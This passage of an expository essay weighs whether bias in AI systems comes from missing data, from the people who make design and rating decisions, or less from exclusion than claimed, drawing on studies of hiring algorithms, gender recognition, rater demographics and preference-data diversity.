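| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Many authors worried about lost jobs or loans, but hardly any measured them. Blodgett and colleagues criticise some papers, including Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper on word embeddings, for citing possible effects in real systems to justify studying something else. Of all the papers, 32 per cent had no apparent moral motive, and these often treated bias as a problem of accuracy.

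Several studies found that software for detecting toxic language rated tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets. As a result, platforms may delete speakers' posts, or speakers may have to change how they write. The ratings also reinforce an old prejudice that their English is bad English. An engineer might see the same result as an ordinary error on a difficult dialect. Blodgett and colleagues argue that researchers should say who is harmed, how and why, and should work with the people affected, since otherwise they will probably measure whatever is convenient.

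Nearly all the papers in Blodgett and colleagues' survey looked for bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked in its data. Few examined how developers had defined the task, instructed annotators or chosen the measure of success. Data could therefore seem a more important cause than it is, because researchers study it more. But Blodgett and colleagues did not compare papers by their authors' backgrounds, so the survey cannot show that different researchers would have made better choices.

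### Why those affected might notice first

Joy Buolamwini, who later audited commercial face-analysis services, was a graduate student at MIT when face-analysis software failed to detect her face. It detected her lighter-skinned collaborators, and it detected her when she put on a white mask. D'Ignazio and Klein use her experience to illustrate what they call the "privilege hazard", meaning that people in the most privileged positions are poorly equipped to recognise oppression because they have not experienced it. They cite figures from the late 2010s showing that women made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google.

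The philosophical basis for this idea is standpoint theory. Its central claim, which Wylie (2003) describes in *Why Standpoint Matters* as a kind of inversion, is that people whom society marginalises may know some things better than those it favours. Marx's followers first made this claim about workers under capitalism, and feminists adapted it to women. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* describes the "double vision" that people at the margins can gain. A cleaner, for instance, has to learn how her employers live, while they can remain ignorant of her life.

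Limited versions of the claim are uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* points out that car mechanics know better than car owners what is wrong with a car. It adds that a complete standpoint theory must specify who has the advantage, on which subjects, compared with whom and on what grounds. Buolamwini was well placed to discover that the software failed on dark skin, but to find out how widespread such failures were, she had to do a systematic audit, which required technical training as well as experience.

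Her case is also a success story that D'Ignazio and Klein chose because it fits their argument, so it does not show how often affected people miss a problem or how often outsiders find one.

### Gender as two visible categories

Automatic gender recognition software, which infers a person's gender from a photograph or video, shows how a decision about categories can cause bias that no amount of data will correct. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) analysed 58 papers on the technology published in leading journals and conferences between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8 per cent treated gender as having only two categories, 72.4 per cent treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3 per cent treated it as visible in the body. Most of the remaining papers did not discuss the question. When one team found a photograph labelled female that did not match their expectations, they wrote, "we suspect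 it is a man in a wig!"

The mistake begins when researchers decide that the only possible labels are "man" and "woman". Annotators then put every face under one of them, and the model learns to do the same. Researchers test the model against the same kind of labels, so the test cannot reveal the problem. If 1 per cent of the people in a test are non-binary (neither men nor women), a system that is right about everyone else is 99 per cent accurate but wrong about every non-binary person. If the annotators have labelled those people as men or women, the system can score 100 per cent. In the earlier example about wedding gifts, a model with a separate value for each group could learn the right answer from more data, but more data of this kind cannot help here because the right answer is not among the labels.

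Developers could add a third label, and some have included transgender people in their training data. Keyes argues that neither step is enough, because developers could not list every non-binary gender and the software would still infer from appearance something that people know about themselves. In interviews from the same year, transgender people were overwhelmingly negative about the technology and doubted that it could recognise something as subjective as gender.

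Misgendering means referring to people as a gender that is not theirs. Keyes cites research linking it to lower self-esteem and a stronger feeling of stigma. The technology could also endanger people. Some papers proposed using it to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom, which could lead to a confrontation or a call to the police. Keyes did not test how often the software misclassifies transgender people, but recommended an audit to measure this.

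Language software can contain the same assumption. Blodgett and colleagues cite work by Cao and Daumé (2019) on systems that determine whom a pronoun refers to. Many of these systems assumed that everyone is either male or female, so they could not properly represent a person whose pronoun is "they".

### Stereotype tests written for one country

Whoever writes a test of stereotypes has to choose the groups, a stereotype about each, and questions that might reveal it. A translator changes the language of the questions but usually keeps the same groups. An American test with items about Black and white people will still have none about Dalits after it is translated into Hindi, so it would miss the caste bias that *ImplicitBBQ* found.

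Translated questions can also fail to test what they were meant to test. An American test might use first names to suggest race, whereas Indian names can reveal caste, religion and ethnicity. A translated list of American slurs would not include *dhobi*, the name of a traditional washing occupation, which Sambasivan and colleagues cite as one of the words used as everyday slurs online.

Gender stereotypes also differ. Women had a slightly larger share of technology jobs in India than in the United States, but nearly 80 per cent of those in India left computing by their thirties, around when many have children. In India, a question about whether a young mother will stay in her job may therefore reveal more stereotyping than one about whether a programmer is a man or a woman. Sambasivan and colleagues ask how developers could adapt a system to India after making it fairer with Western data,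 but they do not test a translated benchmark. How much such a benchmark misses would depend on the country and the translator.

### Raters about whom developers disclose little

The people who recruit and instruct raters in post-training can shape an assistant's behaviour. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for information about who chose the models' goals and how the companies recruited, trained and instructed raters.

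The most detailed figures on who rates AI systems' answers date from 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 53 per cent were in South-East Asia and 17 per cent in the United States, about half were women, and three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, 68 per cent were white, and they were almost evenly divided between men and women.

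These figures are evidence against a simple version of the argument, that models are biased because Western men rate the answers. But OpenAI chose its contractors partly for how closely they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which content was sensitive. The researchers also wrote the guidelines, and they acknowledged that the model reflected their own preferences. Anthropic gave its raters more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

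Instructions also determine which goal takes priority when goals conflict. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta reported in its Llama 2 documents that its annotators put harmlessness first when they wrote example answers to risky requests.

The companies have since disclosed much less. Chalkidis found no further information about raters in OpenAI's documents for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without stating how many people made them or where they came from. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contained nothing about recruitment. In its documents for Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic disclosed only that it used outside companies to manage the workers.

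Chalkidis suggests that the reason may be secrecy, or that companies had little new to report, had turned their attention to reasoning and other abilities, or were replacing human ratings with AI-generated ones. Whatever the reason, outsiders cannot check whether recent raters are representative. They also cannot always tell who chose the goals, because this information was missing from the documents for half of the model families. All six families broadly followed a 2021 framework from Anthropic researchers, who wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, criteria they chose partly because they were "simple and memorable".

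### What the view predicts

If this view is right, changing who makes the decisions should change the system even when the data stays the same. Two teams could start with the same web crawl but write different filters, instruct raters differently and test for different harms. Their two models should differ in how they treat some groups. Adding data without changing who makes the decisions should achieve less, as with the Indian film stars.

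An experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019), which Blodgett and colleagues describe, comes close to testing this. Annotators judged whether tweets were toxic. Those given information about dialect were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African American English as offensive. The tweets were the same, so changing the instructions was enough to change the labels a model would learn from. This supports the claim about decisions, but the experiment did not vary the backgrounds of the people who wrote the instructions. Testing the claim about backgrounds would require experiments that vary the engineers or raters themselves.

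D'Ignazio and Klein call fair representation in datasets and workforces "window dressing" unless institutions change too. One of their examples is CloudWalk, a Chinese company that wanted more African faces for its facial recognition software. Zimbabwe's government agreed to supply them in return for a national face database and surveillance equipment. The deal might make the software more accurate for Zimbabweans, but it would also help a government with a poor human rights record watch them. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) have since proposed consent as a possible new principle for AI research.

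Supporters of this view may be right that institutions matter more than individual staff, but that claim makes the view harder to test. If a company hires more women and its products do not improve, supporters can always reply that the company has not changed enough.

### Disagreement within groups

The main objection is that people in the same group disagree, and that belonging to a group does not guarantee insight into its problems. Wylie and Sismondo's *Standpoint Theory* describes two common forms of this objection. Critics accuse standpoint theorists of assuming that all members of an oppressed group share some essential nature, and of claiming too strongly that the oppressed know better.

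Some evidence for the objection comes from people who favour the view. Being Indian did not make the privileged engineers in Sambasivan and colleagues' interviews alert to caste. Keyes, who is trans, writes that trans people "are not a monolith" and claims to speak only from one experience.

Wylie rejects both assumptions and doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held them. She distinguishes a person's social position from a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of how that position affects what one knows. A woman does not have a feminist standpoint just because she is a woman, but has to work it out, often with others. Kai Milanovich, writing in the philosophy journal *Hypatia* in 2025, likewise argues that a standpoint does not mean accepting whatever marginalised people believe, because the dominant ideology can distort their beliefs too. The philosopher Bright has challenged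 the requirement that a standpoint be achieved.

This reply weakens the case for choosing staff by identity. Tilton (2024) argues in *That's Above My Paygrade* that men can achieve feminist standpoints and white people can achieve Black feminist ones. If so, a company could improve its decisions by training the staff it already has. But D'Ignazio and Klein write that training Google's engineers, 79 per cent of whom were men, in how oppression works might make the imbalance only "very slightly less of a problem".

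Still, members of a group do not have to agree for their presence to matter. Suppose that one in five Dalit testers would notice a chatbot deleting the word "Dalit" from an email, compared with one in 100 other testers. If they notice independently, a team of ten with no Dalit members has this chance of catching the problem:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

With three Dalit members, the chance is much higher:

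1 − 0.99⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 52%

The numbers are invented, and most of the Dalit testers in this example notice nothing. The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on what a tester reports. The Apple employee noticed that Siri's developers were leaving out African American English, but his boss dismissed the question. When Dalit users disagree about whether a chatbot should keep the word, hiring more Dalit testers would reveal the disagreement but not settle it.

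## The view that exclusion explains less than is claimed

Sceptics question whether neglect or prejudice that goes into a system will reappear in its output, as both people who blame missing data and people who blame decision-makers assume. They accept that exclusion sometimes does harm, as when face-analysis software failed to detect Buolamwini, but they doubt that it explains most of the skew in AI systems or that the skew always leaves people worse off. Much of their best evidence comes from hiring, where firms keep records of whom they chose and economists can run experiments.

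### Why biased records need not produce a biased algorithm

An algorithm trained on the records of a firm that has turned away qualified women for years can favor women rather than repeat the bias. Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that this kind of reversal is possible. Their main example is police searches, but they extend it to managers who are biased against Black applicants, and the same reasoning applies to women.

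A firm learns how well people do a job only by hiring them. Prejudiced recruiters demand more of women than of men, so the few women they hire are unusually good. An algorithm trained on the job performance of the people hired will predict that women make excellent employees.

For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply with identical CVs. At interview, the recruiter can tell from things the CVs leave out how likely each person is to do well. In each group, 20 people have a 90 per cent chance of doing well, 40 have a 60 per cent chance and 40 have a 30 per cent chance. The recruiter hires every man whose chance is above 50 per cent, but only women whose chance is above 80 per cent. Of the 60 men hired, 42 (18 + 24) do well, or 70 per cent. Of the 20 women hired, 18 do well, or 90 per cent.

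An algorithm that knows only an applicant's CV and sex will therefore score men at 70 per cent and women at 90 per cent. If the recruiter had applied the lower bar to everyone, both groups would have scored 70 per cent. The recruiter's prejudice has given women an advantage, which Rambachan and Roth call "bias reversal". The true average is 54 per cent in each group, so the algorithm overestimates both, and women by more.

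The result depends on what the algorithm learns to predict. The table shows its percentage scores for the same applicants and the same prejudiced recruiter.

| What the algorithm learns to predict | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people the firm hired did well | 70 | 90 |
| Whether the recruiter hired the applicant | 60 | 20 |
| Whether the applicant did well, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 42 | 18 |
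| Whether people the firm hired did well, if managers overlook five of the 18 successful women | 70 | 65 |

In the second and third rows, the algorithm inherits the recruiter's prejudice. In the last row, the prejudice comes from the managers who judge people's work. Bias reversal requires accurate records of how well people did, even if hiring was unfair. Here the reversal disappears once managers fail to credit more than four of the 18 successful women.

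Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation with records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police between 2008 and 2013. They deleted some searches to create datasets with different degrees of bias against African Americans. Biased officers search African Americans on weaker suspicion and more often find nothing, which makes the group look safer in the records. As the bias grew, an algorithm trained to predict who was carrying contraband rated fewer African Americans as high-risk, while one trained to predict whom the police would search rated more of them as high-risk. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works with realistic data, but because the researchers created the bias themselves, it does not show how often real systems reverse the bias in their data.

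The best reply is that real hiring tools often fail to meet the conditions. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that developers commonly train hiring software to predict recruiters' decisions, as in the second row. Reversal also requires recruiters to notice something useful that the records leave out. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this at a large American company that assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much stricter than others. If the stricter recruiters had been spotting hidden talent, the company should have hired a larger share of the people they chose to interview, but it did not.

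The argument is also weaker for chatbots than for hiring algorithms. In pretraining, language models learn to predict what people wrote, which is closer to predicting a recruiter's decision than to predicting who will do well in the job. There is therefore little reason to expect them to reverse the prejudice in that text. Word embeddings learned from text, for example, still linked women with homemaking.

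### Comparing AI with the people it replaces

A biased hiring tool can still make hiring fairer if the recruiters it replaces are more biased, so the fair test is to compare the two. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci made this comparison in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), using two linked experiments that began with an advertisement for a real web developer job in the United States.

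The first experiment tested whether AI affects who applies. The researchers invited the 726 people who expressed interest, about three-quarters of them men, to answer five interview questions in writing. They told a random subset that AI would evaluate the answers and the rest that a hiring team would. Among those told to expect a hiring team, 52 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men completed the application. Among those told to expect AI, 69 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men did. In a separate survey of 129 technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain why more women applied when they expected AI to evaluate them.

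In the second experiment, 507 people who worked in technology each rated two male and two female applicants on a scale from 0 to 100. When they saw first names, they gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. When they also saw the AI tool's scores, which did not differ significantly between men and women, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The change in the average gap was not significant, but the gap in the highest ratings did change significantly. Evaluators who believed that men were better at web development marked women down by 5.6 points without the AI scores, but by only 0.6 with them.

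Avery and colleagues combined the two effects and estimated that using AI raised the share of women among applicants at the 90th percentile by 160 per cent. To find how biased the tool would have to be to cancel this gain, they cut women's AI scores by 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent and estimated how evaluators would have responded. With a 25 per cent cut, women did worse than without AI only at the very top of the ranking. Even when every woman's score was cut to zero, there were more women around the middle of the ranking than without AI, because more women had applied.

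This calculation assumes that women would keep applying and evaluators would keep trusting the scores, though both might stop if they learned that the tool gave every woman zero. The calculation shows that a moderately biased tool could have improved on this hiring process, but it does not set a safe level of bias for other tools.

A larger study by an overlapping team, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), supports only part of the case. The team recruited 3,296 applicants for three kinds of technology job and invited most of them to record answers to interview questions. This time, telling applicants that AI would assess them did not raise women's completion rate relative to men's. Recording the answers seems to have put women off more than men, since men were 5.1 percentage points more likely to complete a recorded interview. A firm that adopts recorded interviews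 to use AI scoring could therefore lose female applicants before any scoring takes place.

The AI tool rated women more highly than professional recruiters did. Women made up 41 per cent of the people assessed, 37 per cent of the recruiters' top quarter and 52 per cent of the AI's. The AI's top quarter was further from the mix of candidates than the recruiters' was, but this alone does not show which of them was biased. One reason to trust the AI is that its scores predicted who would find a new job within a year better than the recruiters' did, and about equally well for men and women. But finding a job depends partly on other employers, who may also be biased.

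Critics of the comparison can point out that recruiter bias can be reduced without AI. In the 2024 experiment, hiding applicants' names closed the gender gap in ratings. A flawed tool can also do more damage than a flawed recruiter. More than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used the interview platform in the later study, so an applicant whom its software underrates could face the same problem at one employer after another.

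The comparison with humans is also weak evidence of what causes bias. A tool can be fairer than the recruiters it replaces and still be biased because its developers left people out. And in some uses, the AI isn't replacing a biased human. If a chatbot removes the word "Dalit" while polishing someone's email, that person might otherwise have sent the email with the word in it.

### Learning about one group from another

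Sceptics also point out that a model can serve a group adequately even when that group is rare in its training data, because much of what it learns from one group applies to others. A model that has learned from men's job applications that experience with a programming language matters does not have to learn this again from women's. Similarly, a model can apply what it learns in one language to another.

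The earlier example, with 95 noisy examples from group A and five from group B, shows when this helps. Learning about group B from its own five examples gave an expected squared error of 0.2. The model could instead use group A's average as its answer for group B. If the right answers for the two groups differ by d, the expected error is:

d² + 1/95

When d = 0.1, borrowing reduces the error to about 0.02, a tenth of the error from using group B's few examples alone. When d = 1, as with the wedding gifts, borrowing raises the error to about 1.01, five times as large as without it. Borrowing helps if d is less than about 0.44. The argument is therefore most convincing for skills that people everywhere share, such as arithmetic, and least convincing for customs and values, where the groups differ most. A capable model may learn when to borrow, but it needs some information about group B to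 do so.

Li and colleagues found both outcomes when they trained an algorithm on the company's earlier interviews for jobs in consulting, finance and data science and compared its choices with the recruiters'. The algorithm would have raised the share of women among those interviewed from 34 to 41 per cent, but cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants from 9.4 to 4.2 per cent. The researchers estimate that the company would have hired 32 per cent of the people the algorithm chose to interview, compared with 10 per cent of those the recruiters chose.

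The same algorithm had opposite effects on two under-represented groups. Sceptics can cite the result for women as evidence that being in the minority does not necessarily put a group at a disadvantage. But Black and Hispanic applicants were much scarcer than women among the people interviewed, so the contrast also fits the view that missing data causes bias.

A second algorithm makes the missing-data explanation more plausible. It started from the same records but gave a bonus to applicants about whom it was uncertain:

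score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The bonus is larger for people unlike those in the records. This algorithm would have raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants to 24.3 per cent, and the company would have hired an estimated 27 per cent of its choices, slightly below the first algorithm's rate but far above the recruiters'. The first algorithm had apparently passed over many good candidates because its data included too few people like them. The designers could correct this by adding the bonus, which suggests that their decisions mattered as well as the data.

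These hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. They are also based on the company's own hiring decisions as the measure of a good candidate, so if its managers were biased, an algorithm could score well by reproducing their bias.

### What the sceptical view predicts

If models can apply what they learn from one group to another, performance gaps between groups should shrink as models improve, even for groups whose share of the training data stays the same. The gap between English and languages with little text is an obvious one to check. Shrinking gaps alone would not prove the sceptics right, since developers may also have collected more data or hired different people. Gaps in everyday skills that stayed wide over several generations of models, and were widest for the groups with the least data, would be evidence against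 the sceptics' view.

Sceptics also expect to find biases that do not match who was excluded. Men make up most of the AI workforce, so on a simple version of the decision-maker view, models should favour men. Résumé audits in which language models favoured women would be hard to reconcile with that prediction. Sceptics also expect some apparent biases to disappear when researchers reword their questions, a particular concern with surveys of a model's values.

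## Data or people: what the experiments show

The effects of data and people are hard to separate in a real AI system because the same company usually chooses both. A few researchers have run experiments that change one and hold the other fixed.

### Giving engineers different data

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer then had to apply the algorithm to 20,000 people outside the training data. The records came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's true score. About four-fifths of the engineers were on a university training course, and the rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average.

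The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received representative data. The other three received data made up of people who fit the stereotype of who is good at mathematics, which Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) called a "dataset of convenience" in the plan they registered for the experiment. Of these three groups, one got nothing else, another also got a reminder that the data might be biased, and the last got the reminder and a short guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples. To measure bias, the researchers included a matched-pair audit, in which they changed only a person's recorded gender. In all, they analysed 8.2 million predictions.

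The skewed data caused most of the bias. But about a third of the benefit of representative data came through the engineers' effort. Engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to rewards for accuracy, because each extra hour improved their algorithms more.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that code was less biased when written by women, by engineers from minorities, or by engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test of associations between gender and careers. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing scatter rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias. But most engineers who received it did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

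The experiment is good evidence against the idea that developers' backgrounds show up directly in their code. The evidence is weaker for Black and Latino engineers, who together made up only about 5 per cent of the participants, than for women, who made up 29 per cent. The experiment also covered only one task.

A more basic limit is that the experimenters had already made the decisions that matter most according to the decision-maker view. They chose what to predict, whose records to include and how to measure success, and they decided to check for gender bias. An engineer who disliked the dataset could not collect a better one. The result therefore shows that an engineer's identity matters little once somebody else has chosen the data, but not whether a different group would have chosen different data.

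### Why mixed teams can be more accurate

Women's algorithms were no less biased than men's, but they tended to make different errors. Two men's algorithms were more likely to be wrong in the same way, so a team of men gained less from combining its members' predictions. VentureBeat misinterpreted these findings and had to correct its headline and story.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose two algorithms make errors e₁ and e₂ when predicting someone's score. Each error has variance σ², and the correlation between them is ρ. If the team averages the two predictions, the variance of its error is:

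Var((e₁ + e₂)/2) = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If two algorithms are each typically wrong by 10 points, the variance of each one's error is σ² = 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their predictions reduces the variance only to 90, a typical error of 9.5 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance falls to 50 and the typical error to 7.1 points, because one algorithm's overestimate often offsets the other's underestimate.

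Adding more people who make similar errors barely helps. For n algorithms, the variance is:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ten algorithms, this is 82 when the correlation is 0.8 and 10 when the correlation is zero. At a correlation of 0.8, it never falls below 80, however many algorithms there are.

Averaging cannot remove an error that every algorithm shares. If they all rate women 5 points too low, so does the average. In the experiment, most of the bias came from data that all the engineers in a group had received, so a mixed team's predictions would probably have been more accurate but still biased. The correlations in this example are invented. Cowgill and colleagues also averaged the algorithms of engineers who had worked alone, whereas colleagues who build one algorithm together might influence each other and lose some of the benefit of averaging.

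### Changing who rates the answers

A chatbot also learns from the people who rate its answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters who these raters are. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each person five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a small model without safety training, which was sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated each answer for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings.

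The paper reports that men rated answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, but this figure refers to odds. After merging the five-point scale into three points, Ali and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.821, which means that a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than a woman's. If half of women would call an answer toxic, their odds are 1. Men's odds are then 0.821, and the share of men who would call it toxic is:

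0.821 / (1 + 0.821) ≈ 45%

The gap in this example is about five percentage points. Men's odds of seeing a stereotype in an answer were also 21 per cent lower than women's. Men and women did not differ significantly on the other three qualities. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by country, politics or ethnicity.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from men and women. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the better-rated of two answers without needing a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. By comparison, training on everyone's ratings lowered the score by 0.242 from its starting level.

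Changing the raters changes the model only slightly. One reason is that people in the same group disagreed widely. Women's and men's toxicity ratings each scored 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The other groups tested scored between 0.33 and 0.44. A panel of women would therefore be slightly stricter on average, but its members would still disagree about what is toxic.

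The experiment also cannot show which group a model serves better. Black participants tended to rate answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did. When Ali and colleagues trained models on each group's ratings, GPT-4o-mini scored the models trained on Black participants' ratings 0.046 lower for emotional awareness. This may mean only that Black participants liked answers that GPT-4o-mini scores low. Two experts checked 50 of the automated judgements and agreed with 85 per cent of them, but two experts cannot represent every group's idea of emotional awareness. A better test would ask Black users which model they prefer.

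### Combining ratings that disagree

About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed roughly 85 per cent of the time. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling these disagreements. The table shows how much each one lowered the toxicity score compared with the untrained models.

| How the ratings were used | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
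| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgement | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating beat majority voting by 0.084, more than twice the difference between using women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Suppose two people give an answer the lowest toxicity rating, 1, and a third gives it a 5. A majority vote records a 1, as if the third person had agreed. The average is 2.3, which rounds to 2 and still partly reflects the third person's rating.

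Part of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having more data, since it gives 5,475 ratings for 1,761 answers. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave one rating per answer, and averaging still did better by 0.071. Requiring full agreement may have achieved so little because it left only about 260 answers.

Majority voting was barely better than using one rater's judgement. With two or three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Much of what majority voting lost here may therefore have been ordinary information rather than the views of a minority group. With hundreds of raters, ties would be rare, but a minority that consistently disagreed with everyone else would be outvoted every time.

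Other technical choices had effects of similar size or larger. Using a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a choice between "agree" and "disagree". When the researchers trained models for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation, which has a model write several answers and rewards those that score above the group's average, reduced it by only 0.020.

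These results are stronger evidence that decisions matter than that the identity of raters does. But the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and all the prompts concerned gender. Both countries are also WEIRD, so raters from a wider range of countries might have made more of a difference.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rating often isn't evidence of what someone prefers, though developers usually treat it that way. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. PRISM contains an international group's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use scales that run up to 100.

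One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times and rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems harm scores of 100 and 0, although the requests meant much the same.

Such extreme cases are unusual, but smaller contradictions are common. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. By that measure, 20 per cent of similar pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs. This is far above the overall rate, probably because many raters had only a few pairs each.

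The researchers then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave the same exchange conflicting scores. In 57 per cent of them, such as the greeting, there was nothing to have a real opinion about. In 32 per cent, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Another 9 per cent looked like mistakes, and one case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

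Random inconsistency in ratings tends to make differences between groups look smaller. If 30 per cent of ratings were coin flips, a true gap of 10 percentage points between men and women would shrink to 7. The gap Ali and colleagues found may therefore be an underestimate.

The inconsistency in PluriHarms does not look purely random, however. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that developers may be training models on judgements that are too permissive. But consistent raters are not necessarily right. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and such raters could explain part of the pattern. The researchers did not test whether training a model on the filtered ratings improved it.

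Raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency in their ratings. Developers could not fix the inconsistency by recruiting from a different group, and this finding gives them no grounds for dismissing one group's ratings as less reliable than another's.

If people consistently understand a question differently from one another, repeating it will not reveal the difference. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If these readings vary by culture, two groups could appear to have different values because they understood the question differently. Ali and colleagues reduced this risk by giving participants a definition of each quality before they began.

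### Answers that raters never see

Even raters with clear and stable preferences can choose only from the answers they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious rater might prefer an answer that mentions faith. If all the answers are secular, she has to pick one of them, and the preference data will record that she liked it. Recruiting more religious raters would not help, because they would be choosing from the same secular answers.

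To investigate how often this happens, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose between four answers to each. For most prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Two of the answers were at opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

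People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, and nearly all of their English answers fell on the secular and self-expression side. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many models give similar answers, so switching models does not widen the choice. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

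Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched 41 per cent of human preferences. They took the models' lowest score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both, so the figure is not the share of people who liked the answers. The other 59 per cent preferred answers that were more traditional, or more focused on survival, than any model's.

The figure may exaggerate the mismatch. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the default Llama answer, which probably made people look less like the models. Each person's score also rests on few choices, about seven per dimension if the prompts were split evenly between the two. If someone chose at random among answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, enough to make them look mildly traditional or mildly secular. The models' scores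 average over all the prompts, which by itself makes them vary less. But chance does not explain why 21 models all leaned the same way.

To collect preference data, developers usually have a model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15 per cent of sets of four answers produced this way included a traditional one. If each answer independently has a chance p of being traditional, then:

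1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15, so p ≈ 0.04

At that rate, a rater would need to see about 23 answers to have a 60 per cent chance of finding a traditional one. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because differently worded answers can express the same values.

The researchers then asked a model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent, though the instruction mentioned neither. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It helps because a set of answers, much like a team of engineers, is more useful when its members differ.

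Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the wider choice of answers affects what a model learns. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge choose whichever answer best fitted a particular value, such as traditionalism. They changed only the answers on offer. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, models trained on the judge's choices expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. When one model had written deliberately different answers, the trained models did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

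This experiment clearly shows that better raters cannot make up for a narrow choice of answers. In one version, the judge always favoured traditional values, yet the model learned almost nothing from it. The same judge also graded the results. It matched human labels only 78 to 86 per cent of the time, but its errors would have affected both kinds of answers.

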